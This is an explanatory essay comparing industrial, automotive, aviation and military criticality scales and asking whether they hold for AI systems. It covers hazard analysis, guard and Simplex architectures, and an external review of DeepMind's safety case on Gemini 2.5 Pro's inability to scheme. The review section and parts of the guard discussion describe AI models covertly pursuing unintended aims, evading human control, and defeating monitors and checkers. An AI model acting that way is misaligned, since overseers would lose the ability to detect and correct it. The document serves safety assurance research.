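# Whether existing ways of judging system criticality hold for new risks from autonomous and AI systems

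## How system criticality is judged today

A critical system is one whose failure or misbehaviour can have serious consequences. Examples include flight controls, railway signals, reactor protection systems and the software that settles card payments. Engineers and regulators first judge the system's criticality, which is how serious those consequences would be. They then assign the system, or one function of it, to a criticality level on a scale. Each level has set requirements for development, checking and evidence, and its rigour is how strict those requirements are.

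Engineers developed these scales over roughly the past sixty years for machines that had a fixed job and fairly well-known ways of failing, usually with a pilot, driver or plant operator close by. Autonomous and AI systems fit that description less well. They may also bring unprecedented risks, meaning ways or scales of causing harm that have no accident record when someone has to assign the level. Specialists disagree about whether the scales still work for such systems, and much of the disagreement is about how a level is determined.

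### Four kinds of critical system

Engineers usually separate critical systems into four kinds by what is at stake. If a safety-critical system fails, it can kill or injure people or damage the environment. The failure of a mission-critical system, such as a spacecraft's navigation system, can defeat the purpose of a whole project. When a business-critical system fails, the loss is mainly money or reputation. The standard example is a bank's accounting system. A security-critical system holds sensitive data that someone could steal or lose. One system can belong to several kinds at once.

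Existing ways of judging criticality all demand more rigour when the consequences of failure are worse. This is partly because checking a critical system often takes more than half of its development budget, which nobody can afford for every system. NASA, for example, classifies its software partly by how critical it is to the agency's major programmes and how far people depend on it, and sets fewer and less strict requirements for the lower classes.

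Safety-critical systems have the most developed scales, and discussing them requires two more terms, "accident" and "hazard". *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) takes its definitions of both from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. An accident is an unplanned event that causes a loss. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to an accident when the surroundings are bad enough. For example, a delivery robot that loses track of the pavement's edge does no harm on an empty street but may roll into traffic on a busy one. Because the robot's state is the same in both cases, Diemert and Weber hold that engineers can judge safety only for a whole system in its surroundings, although they can measure the reliability of a single part on a test bench.

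Rushby (1994) pointed out in *Critical System Properties* that a computer system can also cause serious harm while operating correctly, if its builders worked to flawed requirements. The scales below differ widely in how far they account for this possibility.

### Industrial plant: safety integrity levels

The most widely copied scale comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Process plants, railways and machine builders have their own versions. The scale has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level applies to a safety function, such as using a sensor, logic unit and valve to cut off the feed to a vessel when the pressure gets too high.

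Each level sets a limit on dangerous failures. The limit applies to the probability of failure when the plant needs the function if it acts only occasionally, and to the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it works continuously.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
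| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

To find the level, engineers estimate the risk without the safety function, decide what risk is tolerable, and divide the first by the second. Suppose an unprotected vessel would burst once in ten years and the tolerable rate is once in 50,000 years. The safety function has to make bursts 5,000 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it has to act. This limit falls in the SIL 3 band.

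Adding a mechanical relief valve that works 99 times in 100 cuts the risk a hundredfold, so the safety function has to supply only the remaining factor of 50, and SIL 1 is enough. Engineers at large plants determine most of their SILs by counting layers of protection in this way. The lower SIL is justified only if the valve and the safety function do not fail for the same reason. If the remaining risk reduction is more than a SIL 4 function can provide, the designers have to add another safeguard or change the plant.

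The failure rates in the table cover hardware that wears out or breaks at random. Design mistakes, including nearly all software faults, are not random in that sense, so the standard addresses them by requiring a stricter development process at each higher level. A SIL belongs to a function whose dangerous failures someone has defined, and a program has no dangerous failures until it does a particular job in a particular plant. People therefore misuse the term when they speak of "SIL 2 software" as if it had a measured failure rate.

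### Road vehicles: severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers adapted the industrial scale in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and changed how the level is determined. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes the method in the 2011 edition. Engineers list the malfunctions that could create a hazard, pair each with a driving situation, and grade each pair for three factors. Severity (how bad the harm would be) runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, fatal injuries. Exposure (how often the situation arises) runs from E0, almost never, to E4, very frequently. Controllability (how well an average driver can avert the harm) runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

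The sum of the three numbers determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero for any of the three numbers, requires only ordinary quality management.

A fault that could kill someone, in a situation that drivers meet all the time and nearly all could handle, has severity 3, exposure 4 and controllability 1. These add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. If drivers could do little or nothing about the same fault, controllability would rise to 3, the total to 10 and the level to D. The two-level difference comes entirely from the driver's ability to prevent the harm, a factor that generally disappears when there is no driver. Exposure affects the total just as much. If the original fault occurred in a situation of exposure class E2, the total would fall to 6 and the fault would get no ASIL,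 even though it could still kill someone. The scale's designers intended this. They aimed to remove unreasonable risk, and did not consider the risk of a deadly event unreasonable if the event was both rare and easy to avoid.

Engineers then write a safety goal for each hazardous event and assign the goal's level to every requirement that serves it. A part that serves several goals takes the highest of their levels. Engineers may lower the levels by splitting a requirement between two redundant parts if the parts are sufficiently independent. For random hardware faults, Schildbach gives a target of 10 failures per billion hours at ASIL D and 100 at ASIL C and B.

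ISO 26262 covers only hazards from malfunctions, meaning departures from what the designers intended. If the intended behaviour is itself unsafe, as in Rushby's case of the flawed requirement, a companion standard has to apply instead.

### Large aircraft: one in a billion

Aviation authorities start from the effect a failure would have on the aircraft. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way for large aeroplanes to meet the agency's safety rule for aircraft systems. Manufacturers work out what would happen if each function of the aeroplane were lost or malfunctioned, and put each such "failure condition" into one of five classes. The class sets both how often the condition may occur and the development assurance level, from E up to A, which determines how strictly the manufacturer must develop and check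 the hardware and software behind the function.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
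| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from rough estimates. According to the FAA, the British authorities certifying Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a ceiling of one in ten million for all system failures together. Because adding up every possible failure was impractical, they assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that ceiling, or one in a billion. The number has not changed since. At that rate, if all the aeroplanes of a type fly 100 million hours in total, the expected number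 of occurrences of any one such condition is 0.1, which is roughly what the FAA means by "extremely improbable".

Besides meeting the rate, a system must have no single failure that could lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA will not accept a calculated rate of one in a billion if experience shows that the condition can occur. The agency describes the numbers as an aid to engineering judgement and says they are not accident-rate goals.

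Engineers can test every state of a simple system, but they often cannot determine what all the states of a complex one are. The FAA therefore accepts disciplined development, known as development assurance, as a substitute for testing every state, and asks for more discipline when the effects of a failure would be worse.

### US military systems: how much the software controls

The fourth scale leaves out the probability of software failure. *System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, rates hardware hazards on a matrix of severity against probability. The department judged this unsuitable for software because most programs are written for one application, and their failure probability is hard to determine at best and cannot be based on historical data. It therefore told contractors to combine severity with the degree of control the software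 has.

Severity has four categories. Catastrophic starts at one death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million. Control has five:

- In category 1, autonomous, the software controls hardware that can cause harm, and nobody and nothing can reliably detect the problem and step in to prevent it.
- Category 2, semi-autonomous, leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act. It also includes displays that call for an immediate response from an operator.
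- In category 3 the software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with several independent backups.
- Category 4, influential, covers information that an operator may use but need not act on to avoid an accident.
- Category 5 has no bearing on safety.

Crossing the two gives a software criticality index, where 1 is the strictest.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
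|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant, fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1 the contractor analyses the requirements, architecture, design and code, and runs in-depth safety tests. Index 2 omits the code analysis, index 3 also omits the design analysis, and index 4 requires only safety tests. If software could contribute to a death, the contractor therefore analyses its code line by line when it acts alone but not at all when it only informs an operator. If the contractor skips the tasks for index 1, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or have someone with the authority formally accept that risk.

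This scale looks the most ready of the four for autonomous systems because autonomy is one of its two axes. But it defines autonomy narrowly, as a control loop with no outside check, so a thermostat could qualify. It does not measure how wide a range of actions the software can choose from. The 2012 text also has no guidance on machine learning. DeLuca and Vega (2024), two Pentagon engineers, reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had listed 62 gaps in the standard and that a revision was under consideration.

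These scales can't be reliably converted into one another, because they are based on different factors. Published comparisons equate ASIL D with aviation's level B, with its level A, or with something in between. A SIL depends on how often the danger would arise and how much of it people will tolerate. An ASIL depends on severity, exposure and how well the driver can control the situation. An aviation level depends on severity alone, and likelihood is a target to prove afterwards. The military index depends on severity and how much control the software has. An argument that "criticality levels" break down for AI may therefore apply to one scale but not another.

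### What the scales take for granted

Five assumptions sit beneath all this, and the scales lean on them unequally.

The first is that the system has a defined function and boundary, since a malfunction can only be checked against a stated function. The Department of Defense defines a system as existing to perform "a designated function within a stated environment with specified results". ISO 26262 begins with a description of what the item does, its limits and its connections to its surroundings. In aviation, engineers are also expected to trace source code back to functional requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies that write the industry's technical standards, have listed this traceability among the points where current certification does not fit machine learning, where behaviour comes from data. They also list the expectation that humans make designs for other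 humans to audit.

Engineers must also identify hazards before they can grade them. A hazard that nobody lists gets no level, which in practice means it is treated as having the lowest. The usual sources are accident data, experience with similar systems, and structured sessions in which a team asks what would happen if each function failed, acted at the wrong moment or gave a wrong answer. These methods can work even for complicated technology. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts wind shear, a sudden change of wind that can bring down an aeroplane on approach. Its software may be very complex, but its failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and no prediction. The list is short because the system has a narrow job, and engineers can write it without understanding the code.

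The standards also differ in how they use likelihood. A SIL calculation needs an estimate of how often the danger would arise, and a wrong estimate gives a wrong level. The exposure class in ISO 26262 plays a similar role, but it is based on driving situations, for which the industry has standard tables. In aviation, a wrong estimate doesn't change the level, but it undermines the proof that the design meets it. The military standard doesn't use a likelihood estimate for software. Regulators have also made exceptions where they could not estimate likelihood. The FAA exempts escape slides and other evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because it could not define suitable evacuation scenarios, and it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. For novel systems with too little data, it asks for extra caution in the analysis or the design, which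 the manufacturer can relax as service experience accumulates. A separate major difficulty is how far anyone can estimate very small probabilities.

Safety calculations also depend on failures being independent. Two channels that each fail once in a thousand times fail together once in a million if they are independent. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that takes out both, the figure is about one in 100,000, ten times worse. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it warns that several conditions, each minor or major by itself, can be catastrophic in combination. But it applies these rules within one aeroplane. The relief valve in the SIL example and the split requirement in a car also concern independence between parts of one system. None of these calculations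 includes what happens in a thousand copies of that system on the same afternoon.

The last assumption is that somebody can intervene. An ASIL explicitly takes the driver's part into account. The FAA does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible, so it uses a yes-or-no judgement. If the crew can reasonably be expected to recognise the warning and respond without being overloaded, the analysis may assume that they do. The military standard relies least on this assumption, because it has a category for cases where no one can intervene and applies its strictest requirements to that category when the harm would be catastrophic or critical.

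### Three kinds of novelty

"New risk" is a loose phrase, and three different things go under it. They damage the scales in different places.

A hazard can be new in the sense that nobody had thought the system could get into a particular dangerous state or do a particular dangerous thing. The listing step then misses it, and no amount of care later makes up for the omission, because the rigour goes to the hazards on the list.

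A known hazard can have a new cause. A faulty sensor or a stuck valve could always make a car brake hard without reason, and now a camera system can do it by mistaking a shadow for a pedestrian. The Department of Defense defines the hazard as the condition that can lead to an accident, and the causal factor as whatever triggers the hazard. Levels based on severity largely do not depend on the cause. Aviation's first assessment covers the functions of the whole aeroplane regardless of how they are built, so a condition that was catastrophic with cables and pulleys is still catastrophic with a neural network. A new cause is more likely to change a SIL, which also depends on how often the hazard occurs. If a new cause makes pressure surges in the vessel ten times as frequent, the risk reduction still needed after the relief valve grows from a factor of 50 to a factor of 500, and the shut-off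 function needs SIL 2 instead of SIL 1. In either case, the prescribed checks may be aimed at the old causes, as when inspectors check a car's wiring but not whether its camera system mistakes shadows for pedestrians.

Finally, a known harm can occur at a new scale. Catastrophic begins at two deaths in civil aviation and at one death or $10 million in the military standard, and the highest automotive class is simply fatal injuries. None of these scales has a higher step, so an accident that kills two people and one that kills two hundred thousand would get the same class, target rate and list of tasks. This hardly matters for an aeroplane, where the number of seats limits the deaths on board, but it matters for anything whose harm has no such limit, or for a fault that reaches every vehicle in a fleet through one software update.

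Most of what people have called unprecedented in autonomous systems so far looks like a familiar hazard with an unfamiliar cause, which is the kind of risk criticality scales handle best. Concerns about advanced AI, however, are mostly about new hazards and harm on a new scale.

### When a scale has failed

After an accident, someone defending a criticality scale can nearly always say that it was misapplied, for example because the team omitted a hazard, chose the wrong exposure class or trusted the driver too much. This is often true. But if that defence is always available, no accident can count as evidence against a scale, and the claim that the existing concepts hold cannot be tested.

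A fair test has to separate flaws in the concept from mistakes in applying it. The concept has failed if a competent team, applying the scale correctly and using everything knowable beforehand, would still have assigned too low a level. Otherwise, the concept holds and the people who used it are at fault.

German product liability law draws a similar line. Schildbach explains that a manufacturer in the European Union is generally liable for damage from a defective product even without fault, but Germany makes an exception if the manufacturer can prove that nobody could have avoided or noticed the defect given the state of technology at delivery. A criticality scale should likewise not be judged with hindsight. But if it gives too low a level because nobody could have known about the risk, that is still a limit of the scale, even though a manufacturer in the same position would not be liable.

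Many accidents are not evidence against any criticality scale. A SIL 1 function is allowed to fail up to one time in ten, so a single failure is within the risk the plant accepted. A function may also have been assigned the highest level and still failed because the prescribed checks missed a fault. That failure shows a problem with the checks, possibly a serious one, but the level was right.

Diemert and Weber's delivery robot example shows how the test works. They imagine a city that paints the edges of some pavements red, almost overnight, so that the robot no longer recognises them. Suppose the robot then drives into the road and causes a crash. Nobody could have foreseen the red paint, but anyone could have listed "robot leaves the pavement" as a hazard and graded it as potentially fatal. The scale passes the test whether or not the team did this, because either the level was right and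 only the cause was new, or the team misapplied the scale.

Under the military standard, a team would correctly put a program that advises an operator in control category 4, because the operator need not act on the advice to avoid an accident. With catastrophic severity, that gives index 3, and nobody analyses the design or the code. If the advice proves good over some months and the operators stop checking it, the program effectively controls the outcome and belongs in category 1 or 2, where the index is 1. The original level was then too low, even though the team followed the rules. Whether this counts against the scale depends on whether a competent team should have foreseen this reliance. Decades of experience with automation suggest that it should have for an ordinary advisory display, but the answer is much less clear for a system whose uses are not settled when it is graded.

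## The case that the existing concepts hold

A bus that runs over a pedestrian does the same damage whether a person, a hand-written program or a neural network was steering it. Criticality measures that damage, so on this view the technology inside a system doesn't change its criticality level, only how hard it is to meet the requirements that come with the level. AI developers should apply the existing method in full, which most of them have not yet tried to do.

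In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020), who work for a railway manufacturer and a certification company, argue that safety integrity levels (SILs) still apply to systems that use AI. An engineer determines a SIL by treating the control system as a black box and considering only the consequences of a wrong output, so the method also works for a neural network. A self-driving car needs a SIL, as does a nursing robot that hands out medicine or lifts patients. An assistance system normally does not if a human can always override it. For face recognition, the requirement depends on how the result is used. The same algorithm could need no SIL for sorting holiday photos and a high one for unlocking a dangerous machine.

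Existing hazard analysis can be applied to a learned system, as a medical example shows. McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, rebuilt an earlier research system that had learned by trial and reward to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The treatment includes vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinicians know that a sudden large change in dose can make blood pressure dangerously high or low, or disturb the heartbeat. The hazard was therefore easy to define without reference to neural networks, as a dose change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between one treatment step and the next. The learned system recommended a change this large for 35% of patients, while hospital records showed that clinicians had made one for 2.6%.

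This example favours the existing concepts, since doctors already knew the hazard and the network only added a new cause. But it does show that people can discover that a network is dangerous without understanding how it works. McDermid's group at the University of York takes the same position on autonomous systems generally. *The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, states that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", although engineers must add methods for machine-learned perception and decisions.

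A SIL depends on the tolerable rate of harm as well as on the harm, and people seem to tolerate a death less when a computer was driving. One judgement puts the difference at a factor of 100, which raises the required risk reduction by the same factor, or two levels. The technology therefore does affect the SIL, through public attitudes, but the same calculation still applies because only one of its inputs changes.

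### Four questions and eight steps

The fullest version of the position comes from Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, who had made the point about flawed requirements in 1994. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, ask four questions about any critical system. What is the system? How good does it have to be? How does its criticality affect the way people develop it? And how much should anyone trust it? Engineers of aircraft and reactors answer them by working through a process that the two simplify to eight steps:

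1. Describe the environment, including the people and other systems in it. For an autopilot, this covers the aeroplane, the weather and the ways its sensors fail.
2. State what the system is to do, as effects on that environment, such as holding the altitude within a certain range.
3. Analyse the hazards, such as the nose pitching down when nobody commanded it.
4. Write safety requirements, with acceptable failure rates and any backup layers.
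5. Check that these requirements remove or reduce every hazard, and repeat the analysis, because each remedy brings hazards of its own. A fire suppression system can also fail.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements.
8. Assemble an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

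Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure in step 7, which covers the code and is what most people think of as making software safe. They trace the failures that did happen to step 5, often with roots in the four steps before it. For example, before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, nobody had dealt properly with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. This is good evidence for their position, because if accidents come mainly from misjudging the world around the machine, a new kind of machine is a poor reason to drop the steps that deal with that world.

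Defenders of the existing concepts mainly complain that AI developers treat the model as the whole system. The system also includes the staff who supervise the model, members of the public who use it in ways nobody planned, and the infrastructure that sends out its updates. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty update crashed computers around the world, had nothing to do with AI capabilities, but an AI service could fail in the same way. Such ordinary failures also use up part of the risk that people will accept. If a service may cause one serious incident in ten years and its update machinery already accounts for half of that, the AI may cause no more than one in twenty years, so its criticality goes up.

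Assessors also miss hazards when they draw the boundary too narrowly. As Bloomfield and Rushby read them, the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit focused on malicious users of very powerful future systems. The commitments left out the harm that a mediocre system can do without a malicious user, for example by doing people's jobs badly, and small harms that become intolerable when millions of copies repeat them.

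The two also want evaluators to judge how critical the decision is, as well as the system, by considering how much harm would happen before anyone noticed the decision was wrong and whether they could recover from it. Suppose a company offers a model on its own servers, then considers publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. It can withdraw the hosted version within hours, but it can never recall the published one. A scale that grades only the system misses this difference. The suggestion is sensible, but it adds to the old concepts, since none of the industrial, automotive, aviation and military scales includes it.

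### Why more effort is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby think it is a mistake to respond to a high criticality level by just doing more of the same. Their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), gives rough failure rates for different levels of assurance. Weak assurance supports a rate of about one in a thousand, modest assurance one in a million, and the strong assurance used for airliners one in a billion. For risks to human existence, they suggest one in a trillion. They call these figures speculative, but the gaps between them matter more than the exact values.

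For less critical systems, a team can rely largely on statistical tests and operating experience, but for the most critical ones nobody can run enough tests, so most of the confidence has to come from understanding how the system works and why it cannot do certain things. Running ten times as many tests gives roughly a tenfold improvement at best, and reducing the probability of failure from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes a millionfold improvement. This is why assurance for the most critical avionics typically costs more than developing the system. It is also why Bloomfield and Rushby object when developers speak of catastrophic biological or nuclear risks and then assess them by red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Red-teaming may be a reasonable way to start exploring such risks, but it is a method suited to ordinary levels of criticality.

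High criticality calls for arguments that a system's design rules out a failure, not just that the failure is unlikely. For example, some people fear that a civil reactor could explode like an atomic bomb. An engineer could calculate that the fuel is very unlikely to come together in the wrong way, but a much stronger argument is that the core, by design, does not contain enough fissile material for such an explosion. Nobody can yet make this kind of argument about the inside of a large neural network.

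### A criticality rating for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the method on a frontier model in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed Google DeepMind's published safety case, which argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, or four person-months in all, and had little contact with DeepMind. Bloomfield co-wrote the review and developed its method with Rushby, so this test of their position comes from people who already favour it.

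DeepMind had published no criticality analysis, so the reviewers made their own from the three factors that carmakers use:

- **Severity.** The safety case concerned "severe harm" but did not define it. The reviewers settled on losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident, and put this in the highest class of any recognised scale.
- **Exposure.** The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that reach billions of people. The reviewers judged exposure substantial in either case.
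- **Controllability.** Scheming is covert by definition, and human supervisors get tired of alerts and come to trust machines too much. The reviewers concluded that nobody could assume good control.

Together these indicated high criticality. Barrett and colleagues write that a comparable profile in a car or an aircraft would trigger the strictest requirements, including formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment.

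The safety case fell well short of that. It did not make clear whether the system was the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and monitors. It described three threats in prose, where an established industry would expect a traceable list of hazards with causes and severities. It set no target for risk, did not tie its tests to particular safety requirements, and gave no estimate of the remaining risk. The reviewers blame the state of the field more than DeepMind, whose openness they praise. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, so the gap is less damning if it was research.

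The exercise helps the case for the existing concepts. A small team, using mostly public documents, applied a scale designed for cars to a risk with no accident record and did not assign too low a level. But the result depended heavily on the inputs. The subject of the safety case determined the severity, and the premise that the model was covertly scheming largely determined the controllability.

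The reviewers also used "exposure" mainly to mean how many people and systems the model could reach, whereas in ISO 26262 it means how often a dangerous situation arises. That difference could determine the rating. With severity and controllability both at their maximum of 3, an exposure of 4 gives a total of 10 and ASIL D, the strictest level, but an exposure of 1 gives a total of 7 and only ASIL A. Nobody knows how often a model is in a situation where scheming would work, so the reviewers were right not to assign an ASIL.

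### Letting a simple part carry the level

If a system needs a high criticality level and nobody can produce the evidence for its AI component, engineers can add a guard, a simple and well-understood component that checks or overrides the AI. The guard is then held to the high level, and the AI component to a low one or none. In late 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby found no such architecture in any of the company or national AI safety frameworks they had examined. In those frameworks, mitigation meant adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

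The idea of backing up a complex component with a verified fallback is older than modern AI. *GURU* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture that Lui Sha described in 2001. In that architecture, a decision module switches control to the fallback whenever the complex component nears the limits of safe operation. Aerospace engineers have since used it for flight control and spacecraft.

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes a plant that already has an independent shutdown system. Its engineers add an AI controller, keep the old controller in reserve, and let a monitor choose between the two in every control cycle. If the AI behaves badly and the monitor misses it, the plant shuts down more often than it should, which is expensive but is a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. To argue that the plant is safe, the engineers have to show only that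 the new parts cannot interfere with the shutdown system, and the AI may even go on learning while it runs.

The job is harder without a separate shutdown system, because engineers must then show that the monitor will detect trouble and hand control to the old controller in time, that the old controller can recover from whatever state the process is in at that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can stop it from doing so. Whether this works depends mostly on how fast the process can go wrong.

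Suppose an AI controller swings a robot arm out of its permitted zone about once a year. A guard with its own sensors then cuts the power, but fails to do so one time in 5,000, which is within the SIL 3 band. If the controller and guard fail independently, a dangerous swing gets through about once in 5,000 years, even though the AI alone would be far from acceptable.

Suppose that one swing in a hundred has a cause that also disables the guard, such as glare that blinds both sets of sensors. A dangerous swing then gets through about once in 98 years, roughly fifty times as often as it would without the shared cause. Improving the guard tenfold would hardly help, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all the failures.

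Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the failure rates of two systems, because nobody can feasibly validate that the failures are independent and some situations are hard for every system that has to interpret them. In one San Francisco accident, an ordinary car struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a driverless taxi and was then dragged along the road. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise warns that shared faults in sensing, models or timing can defeat both the check on a command and the fallback behind it.

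Much therefore depends on whether the guard can work without AI. A drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace can have a guard that uses ordinary navigation equipment. A self-driving car's guard has to know where the pedestrians are, and detecting them well takes machine learning, which brings back the kind of component that nobody could show to be safe. Simple automatic braking avoids this problem, but it deals mainly with collisions ahead, whereas one American study needed 37 categories to classify crashes. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) calls the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. Designers normally forbid monitors from using the AI's output, but the paper proposes allowing some use of it under conditions that preserve the safety guarantee.

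Where a sound guard is possible, the benefit is large. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves that if a check holds for whatever the AI proposes, developers can retrain or replace the AI without reopening the safety case. A poor AI then causes more refusals and fallbacks but doesn't make the system less safe. But designers can lose this property without noticing, for example by skipping the check when the AI reports high confidence. Repeated attempts also increase the risk. If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 50 unsafe proposals is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

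### Spending the failure budget on the model

Braband and Schäbe propose allocating part of the permitted rate of dangerous failures to the AI model when the AI itself has to meet a safety integrity level. The failure rates in IEC 61508 do not cover ordinary software, but they argue that a learned model is different because it is in effect a statistical model and makes errors at some rate even when its developers did everything properly.

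At SIL 1, where the limit is one failure in ten, Braband and Schäbe give half of the budget, 0.05, to the hardware and half to the AI. Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement, where calling a left object "right" is the dangerous mistake. The probability of that mistake is α. But α depends on the average and the spread of the measurements, and the system has to learn both from a sample. They therefore assume cautious limits for these values and add an allowance γ, the chance that a true value lies outside its limit, once for each. The budget becomes

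α + 2γ = 0.05,

which they meet with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. For SIL 4 the whole budget is 0.0001, and the same split would leave α at one in 40,000 and γ at one in 80,000.

This approach is attractive because the consequences still determine the level and only the underlying calculation changes. But the calculation works because the example assumes that the measurements follow a normal distribution, and nobody knows the true distribution of real images or text. It also assumes that future inputs will resemble the training sample, which fails if someone chooses the inputs to cause errors. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic, and they pose an open challenge to make the safety argument for a classifier of points on a plane when nobody knows what process produced the points. Without such an argument, they see two ways to avoid an extensive assessment: use the AI where nothing critical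 depends on it, or put a simple checker behind it.

They also have to address IEC 61508 itself, which lists artificial intelligence as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. They read this entry as applying to AI that corrects faults or reconfigures a control system while it runs, not to AI that performs the control function.

### A guard needs a hazard

The main objection to this argument is that engineers must specify what a guard should prevent. They can draw a boundary in airspace or set a limit on a drug dose, but they would find it much harder to specify what a guard for a general-purpose language model should check, because the same model may draft contracts in one office and control laboratory equipment in another.

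Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this. They write that machine learning in general makes steps 6 and 7 difficult because nobody understands in detail how a learned system works. Foundation models, which developers train broadly so that others can adapt them to many uses, also make steps 1 to 5 difficult because the developer does not know the environment. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to steps 1 to 5.

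Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the early steps to whoever builds the application, and asking which general claims about the model would help that person most. A specific job makes hazards easier to predict. It can also remove some, since a medical adviser never needs to query its underlying model about chemical weapons. Imagining a careless or malicious person in the same job often reveals hazards. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users and was producing racist messages within a day, which Bloomfield and Rushby think the company should have anticipated. For the model itself, they suggest working through representative applications and borrowing the idea of design basis events, the justified worst cases that a nuclear plant must withstand. They doubt, however, that anyone can list enough of these events for AI.

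This reply is stronger than critics may expect, because many uses of general-purpose models have an environment that someone could describe. DeepMind could have stated which teams would use Gemini 2.5 Pro, with which tools and under whose supervision, and the 2026 reviewers were right to ask for this information.

Hazard analysis of each application works less well for dangers that belong to no particular application. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" safety, which concerns a context of use, from "upstream" concerns about the model itself, such as whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. A firm that builds a contract-drafting tool has little reason to put either of these on its hazard list, and if the model's developer leaves hazard analysis to such firms, it will not list them either.

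Bloomfield and Rushby write that guards and internal monitors may prove inadequate for the most capable general systems, and that engineers will need new methods. They also want several grades of catastrophe below "existential", which the established scales lack, each with its own degree of monitoring and assurance. Their case that the old concepts hold is strong for an AI system with a defined job. A model without a defined job can still get a high level, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but its developers cannot write safety requirements or build a guard for hazards that nobody has identified.

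## Extending the scales to autonomous and learning systems

Many engineers and standards bodies want to keep the structure of the existing scales, in which worse consequences require more rigour, but replace the inputs that no longer make sense when a machine drives itself or learns its behaviour from data. Cars are the clearest case because one of the three inputs to their scale is the driver's ability to prevent harm.

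### A car with no driver

Under ISO 26262, a potentially fatal fault in a common situation gets only ASIL B if nearly all drivers could handle it. In a driverless car nobody can, so the controllability score rises from 1 to 3. This raises the total of the severity, exposure and controllability scores from 8 to 10, and the level to ASIL D. Schildbach expects this for automated vehicles generally, because the person on board may be blind or may never have learned to drive.

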